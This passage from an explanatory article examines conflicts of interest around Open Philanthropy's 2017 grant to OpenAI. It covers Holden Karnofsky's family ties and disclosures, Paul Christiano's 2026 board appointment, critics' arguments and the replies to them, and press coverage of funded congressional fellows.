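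Karnofsky's disclosures were not always complete. After a reader raised the issue, he edited one post to say that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic and also held equity in OpenAI, which he said he should have included before. He declined to give the amount, arguing that readers did not need it to put his statements in context. Readers can tell the direction of his interest from such a disclosure, but its size matters too. When Karnofsky joined Anthropic, investors valued the company at $60 billion, so every tenth of a percent was worth $60 million on paper.

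He objected to people inferring his opinions from his marriage, and said they had guessed wrong more than once. But he said he had not meant to deny that the conflict affected his views. As evidence of his independence, he cited his public support for a pause in AI development, and said he thought most of what he advocated would reduce the value of the equity if it had any effect.

Karnofsky took a leave of absence as Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive in 2023, then became its director of AI strategy. He said that his new role would carry no authority over grants, a safeguard absent from the 2017 page. In 2024 he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

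He joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, but the next month *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of powerful models. He was a "member of technical staff" and reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, rather than to his wife or brother-in-law. The move made it clear where his interests lay, but it also put three close relatives in influential positions at one company.

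### Christiano returns to OpenAI

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing advanced AI models. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and can halt a model's release. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the Foundation said he would only be a non-voting observer there.

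In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 15% over three years and said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices. He also wanted outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that nobody could have applied to Karnofsky's years on the board.

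His two roles in 2026 closely resembled the pair that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017. Back then he worked for OpenAI while advising a funder that was deciding whether to support it. Now he was helping to govern OpenAI while serving as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, including those of leading companies. This time the Foundation included a remedy in a footnote to its announcement, stating that as a government adviser he would recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal from all model evaluations is important because a director of OpenAI could also have an interest in how the government rates OpenAI's competitors.

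That one sentence specified what the person with the conflict would stop doing, which the 2017 page had not, but it covered only his government work. The Foundation set no public terms for his conduct on the OpenAI committee, which might have to respond to findings from the agency he advises. It also did not discuss his finances or personal ties. Christiano addressed some of this when readers questioned him online. He said that he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still owned none, and that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement in 2021, which included a non-disparagement clause.

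## What have critics argued from the disclosures, and what are the replies?

Critics have argued that Open Philanthropy lent its reputation to OpenAI, that the conflict of interest looked bad or biased the decision, that OpenAI may have promoted Karnofsky's relatives to influence him, and that the people responsible should lose influence. The arguments about appearance and bias have the best support because they rest mainly on ties that Open Philanthropy itself disclosed. The claim about promotions is conjecture. Most of the debate took place online among effective altruists and people working on AI safety, some of whom knew those involved.

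### Did Open Philanthropy pay with its reputation?

One of the earliest criticisms did not depend on the personal ties. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) disagreed with people who had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have. He reasoned that if the money was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the public support of a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

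Hoffman thought this support was harmful because he believed OpenAI was adding to the danger from AI. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he recalled that the people who first raised the alarm wanted researchers to work out how to align an AI's goals with human ones before rushing to make AI more powerful. In the comments on his post about the board seat, he said his main worry was that a newcomer deciding where to put resources a year later would see Open Philanthropy funding both OpenAI and MIRI, hear no public criticism of OpenAI, and assume that the experts agreed.

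Commenters proposed other explanations. One, who disclosed a friendship with "the strongest link" between the two organisations, suggested that OpenAI would have given the seat away but charged for it so that it could more easily refuse others. The same commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy might have been funding a secret project, or had $30 million to spend on AI and nowhere else to put it, but later clarified that these scenarios were all invented and not based on inside information. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars was only pledged, so $30 million could be a large share of the cash it had, and suggested that the grant might be a trial that Open Philanthropy would extend if it went well.

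Hoffman accepted that the first scenario was probably mostly true, and thought it fitted his own account. He objected that most of the alternatives required someone to mislead the public. For example, if Open Philanthropy had just needed somewhere to put $30 million, its statement that the case for the grant depended on the partnership would have been false.

The point about pledges was the most damaging to Hoffman's argument. A grant of $10 million a year was far from nominal compared with OpenAI's actual spending, so the amount doesn't show that OpenAI was really after an endorsement. Hoffman's reply was that if the money was significant, Open Philanthropy was substantially expanding an organisation that made AI more dangerous. This is a different objection, and it depends entirely on his view of OpenAI.

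Later critics argued that the grant gave OpenAI moral legitimacy among effective altruists, quietened potential opponents and encouraged people to work there. One participant in a 2024 debate thought that years of work by such recruits were worth far more than $30 million. But a commenter on Hoffman's post doubted that OpenAI needed the help, since it had famous founders and was already getting the talent it wanted. A participant in a later discussion said Altman was relaxed about the offer, with "no worries" if Open Philanthropy declined.

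Early employees' accounts of why they joined would help settle this, as would messages in which OpenAI's leaders discussed how much they valued the support. The disclosed ties also affect how much the endorsement should have counted. Readers who knew that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers had a reason to discount it that people who saw only the grant's size lacked.

### Does it matter how the grant looked?

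In an online discussion about conflicts of interest in effective altruism, one participant proposed that grant reviewers recuse themselves when their housemates apply for money. Another cited the OpenAI grant as evidence that this did not always happen, calling it "infamous enough that even I know about it". The second participant saw nothing in Open Philanthropy's description of its process to suggest that Karnofsky or the advisors from OpenAI had stayed out of the decision.

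The critic argued that such grants weaken trust, set a bad example and make it harder for people to get serious concerns heard, even if everyone involved behaved well. The critic took no position on whether anyone had acted improperly, and added that a rule against apparent conflicts would spare outsiders from deciding how suspicious each case was.

A third user asked whether, in hindsight, anyone thought the grant was "fishy". The user had assumed that everyone named in the disclosure worked for Open Philanthropy, and the critic explained that Amodei and Christiano worked for the grantee. The mistake shows that readers could easily miss the significance of a two-sentence disclosure. The question is fair but doesn't answer the critic, because even if a grant turns out well, applicants may still conclude that friendship helps them get funding.

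A better reply is that a strict rule would restrict grantmakers' personal lives too much. Someone familiar with the AI safety community in Berkeley, California, wrote that grantmakers and researchers there went to the same parties and worked in the same offices, and that nearly everyone in those circles received money from Open Philanthropy. If it refused to fund any organisation with a possible conflict, many of its grantmakers could not date anyone in their social circle. This is a strong objection to banning such grants, but the proposal about housemates was only that the reviewer step aside.

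The post that began the discussion of Berkeley suggested a less intrusive form of disclosure. For each field, Open Philanthropy could publish the share of its funding that went to organisations whose leaders had current or past intimate relationships with its grantmakers. Outsiders could then see how common such ties were without learning who was involved. Rice found that six of 11 AI-risk grants carried disclosures in 2017. This is a crude version of the proposed figure, since it counts grants rather than money and covers many kinds of tie.

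A survey of applicants and outside researchers could measure how much the grant reduced their trust. Without one, the critic's best evidence is that people still cited the grant years later as an example of what to avoid.

### Could the ties have swayed an honest person?

The argument about bias came up in a thread on an unrelated Open Philanthropy grant to an organisation called Helena. One participant said it made sense to raise nepotism over the OpenAI grant, and that they would have been highly suspicious if they had not trusted Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy so much.

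A critic replied that trust was not enough. The critic was confident that Karnofsky had sincerely believed the grant would do more good than harm, and did not find the stated reasoning unreasonable. But the decision was close and its possible consequences were enormous, including faster AI development and more companies competing to build it. The critic argued that conflicts of interest can bias anyone's judgment in such decisions through self-deception.

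Karnofsky had accepted that close relationships greatly raise the risk of bias, so the two sides disagree less about psychology than about what to do. Critics who make this argument already assume he was honest, so vouching for his honesty doesn't answer them. But their argument shows that bias was possible, not that it changed the result, and a biased person can still make the right choice.

The critic also weakened the case by bringing in later events. They pointed out that the Amodeis' vice-president posts probably helped them raise money for Anthropic, which had by then raised at least $704 million. Karnofsky could hardly have counted on any of this in March 2017. His motives at the time were affection, loyalty and respect for the judgment of people he lived with, which can be powerful but are different from a financial interest.

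Open Philanthropy's internal records could largely settle the question. They might show whether someone with no ties to OpenAI examined the same evidence and reached the same view, what the strongest case against the grant was, and how seriously anyone considered a similar partnership with DeepMind.

### Did OpenAI promote Karnofsky's relatives to influence him?

One criticism concerns capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the body it oversees. In several online comments, a critic suggested that OpenAI might have made Daniela Amodei and her brother vice presidents in the hope of influencing Karnofsky, and compared this with companies that hire regulators' relatives. When another user asked who the regulator was supposed to be, the critic named Karnofsky, whom Open Philanthropy had put on OpenAI's board to influence safety and governance.

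This is conjecture. The critic had no document or witness to support it, and claimed only that a causal link was plausible.

The dates are consistent with the theory but do little to support it. Both siblings became vice-presidents after the grant, while Karnofsky was on the board, but any promotion between 2017 and 2021 would fit that description. The theory also leaves out who at OpenAI made the appointments and whether that person wanted anything from Karnofsky.

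Merit is a simpler explanation. Dario Amodei was already an OpenAI researcher when Open Philanthropy made the grant, and according to a later forum account, he led much of the work on making OpenAI's models more capable. That would make him an obvious choice for vice-president of research. Less is public about why OpenAI hired his sister, but she went on to co-found and run a major AI company, which suggests that OpenAI had good reasons of its own to hire her.

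Later events are also evidence against a plan to secure a friendly director, though only modest evidence, since a plan can fail. The siblings fell out with Altman and left, and Karnofsky gave up his seat because of Anthropic, the company they founded. One forum user looked into the dates and decided that the truth was "more boring" than the theory, mainly because Anthropic was the reason Karnofsky had left the board. That is right about his departure but doesn't explain the promotions.

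Another user replied that any attempt at capture might have been mutual. The user argued that if Open Philanthropy wanted to make OpenAI safer, exchanging money for a board seat and the promotion of safety-minded employees would be a good way to do it. On this view, the promotions were a sign that the grant was working. The user acknowledged that this reply didn't explain how Open Philanthropy judged who was safety-minded. There is also no public evidence that Karnofsky pushed for either promotion, so the reply is as speculative as the original criticism.

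A more modest concern is that Karnofsky could have found it harder to oppose OpenAI's leaders because his wife had a job and equity there, whatever their reasons for hiring her. Testing the stronger claim, that this was planned, would take records of who proposed the appointments, which other candidates OpenAI considered, whether Karnofsky recused himself, and how he voted before and after.

### Should the people involved lose influence?

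In 2024, a critic made a much broader argument on an AI safety forum: nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any part in future decisions about AI safety, and objective third parties might also need to re-examine every major decision those people had influenced. The critic's premises were that OpenAI was putting progress ahead of safety, that this was predictable because companies rarely turn down huge profits and power, and that people who face no consequences for terrible decisions have nothing at stake. The post named Karnofsky and Christiano and quoted the relationship disclosure in full, though the critic admitted to knowing nothing about Open Philanthropy's internal workings.

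The first reply quoted the grant page to show that Open Philanthropy's main aim had been to influence OpenAI, not to speed it up, so showing that OpenAI had turned out badly was not enough to show that the grant was a mistake. Another participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial in itself, so it had not given the money only to get a board seat.

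The critic agreed about the main aim and argued that the grant had achieved little in governance, since the board had failed to keep Altman out in 2023. The critic also argued that the grant had made OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people to work there. The critic roughly estimated that the same $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of MIRI for about a decade or saved the lives of some 1,300 children.

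Defenders answered that a grant can fail without having been foolish. When the board removed Altman, prediction markets showed a real chance that he would not return, and if he hadn't, people would have judged the grant's effect on governance very differently. One forum user wrote the day after the firing that seeking influence at OpenAI still looked like a good bet, but Altman was back within days. Another thought the real mistake was failing to keep the board seat, which had become one of the most valuable assets held by people concerned about AI safety.

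Participants also disagreed about incentives. One argument was that punishing people for grants that go wrong would push funders towards safe, unremarkable choices, especially since few people notice the opportunities a cautious funder passes up. As a compromise, one participant suggested treating money wasted on a reasonable gamble more leniently than support for something clearly likely to do harm. Another would have judged leaders by how they had treated their opponents at the time, with more forgiveness for those who admitted that a decision was difficult and listened to objections than for those who brushed critics aside.

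In the sharpest exchange, which was about scapegoating, one participant thought the demand for punishment would make it harder to learn what had gone wrong, because an investigation would need help from the people involved. They cited "blameless" reviews in medicine, aviation and software, where staff look for the causes of an accident without accusing anyone. A second participant objected that such reviews work when the head of an organisation is examining subordinates' mistakes, and asked who Karnofsky and Christiano answered to. The first conceded that this made a difference to their argument, and said a call for an investigation or an apology would have been easier to support.

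The critic quoted the disclosure, but none of the argument's three premises depends on Karnofsky's ties to people at OpenAI. The disclosure also doesn't show that Christiano helped decide on the grant. It is, however, a good reason to have someone without ties to either organisation conduct any review.

### Did the money change OpenAI's course?

Several of these arguments assume that the grant made a real difference to OpenAI. The commenter who had debriefed with Karnofsky also defended the grant, and put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without it at effectively zero. The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. If so, the grant delayed the for-profit arm. The other possibility the commenter raised was that the original backers might have given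 more.

A critic replied that OpenAI might have run out of money before it produced anything impressive enough to attract a backer like Microsoft, which later invested $1 billion. The critic compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, so more money means more chances. The critic acknowledged that $30 million would add little if OpenAI had access to far more money.

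The critic chose those numbers only as an illustration. They imply that the chance of at least one breakthrough in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the grant pays for 30 draws.

| OpenAI's other money | Chance without the grant | Chance with the grant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 26 points |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% | about 10 points |
| $1 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | almost none |

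The middle row is close to the contributions OpenAI recorded from other sources between 2016 and 2019. The defender's position is closer to the bottom row, since they argued that OpenAI could have called on the rest of its backers' pledges. The tax filings show that OpenAI did not receive most of that money in those years, but they don't show whether the backers would have paid if asked. The best evidence would be correspondence with the backers, particularly after Musk left in 2018.

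The defender also rejected the comparison with an urn. They had sat on the board of Vicarious, the third company that Open Philanthropy had considered in 2017, and had seen it raise money repeatedly with a good story and smaller achievements. Without the grant, OpenAI would have needed to replace only $30 million, not persuade someone to invest a billion. The grant therefore probably did not save OpenAI, though it could still have affected how fast OpenAI grew and the terms on which it raised money.

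### The ties in the press

By late 2023, reporters were using Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies to question its influence on government. Brendan Bordelon of Politico wrote a series on the subject, according to the *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*. In October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Lazzaro's summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023). One fellow had come to a senator's office directly from OpenAI. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

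Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest, although a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. They feared that a focus on long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would restrain AI companies now. The funder's friends, relatives and investments at OpenAI and Anthropic suggested a motive to favour policies that helped those companies. Effective altruists who discussed the report online found much of it unfair, but one thought it very reasonable to bring up the investments, board seats and marriage.

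Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, stressed its separation from Horizon. He also argued that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, giving smaller developers an advantage. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian disagreed, telling Politico that limits on who could work on "risky" AI would favour the companies already leading the field. Which effect a law had would depend on how it was written. A rule that applied only above a high threshold would fit Levine's description, while a costly licence required of every developer would protect the leading companies.

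When Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, Mathews and Goldman cited his old household ties to show how long he had been close to its founders. They reported that he and Daniela Amodei had lived with her brother while the couple were engaged. The 2017 disclosure did not include where she lived. Mathews and Goldman were writing about family connections at Anthropic and did not mention the grant.

Later in 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it took no policy positions, did not screen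 fellows for their beliefs, and left their work entirely to their host offices.

The article mentioned neither the OpenAI grant nor Karnofsky's marriage, and without such ties it is harder to portray fellows funded by a philanthropist as representing the industry. Its main example, support for limits on selling advanced chips to China, has long been a concern of many effective altruists. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had argued that American companies were not short of such chips, so the fellows were not simply repeating his views, at least on this issue.
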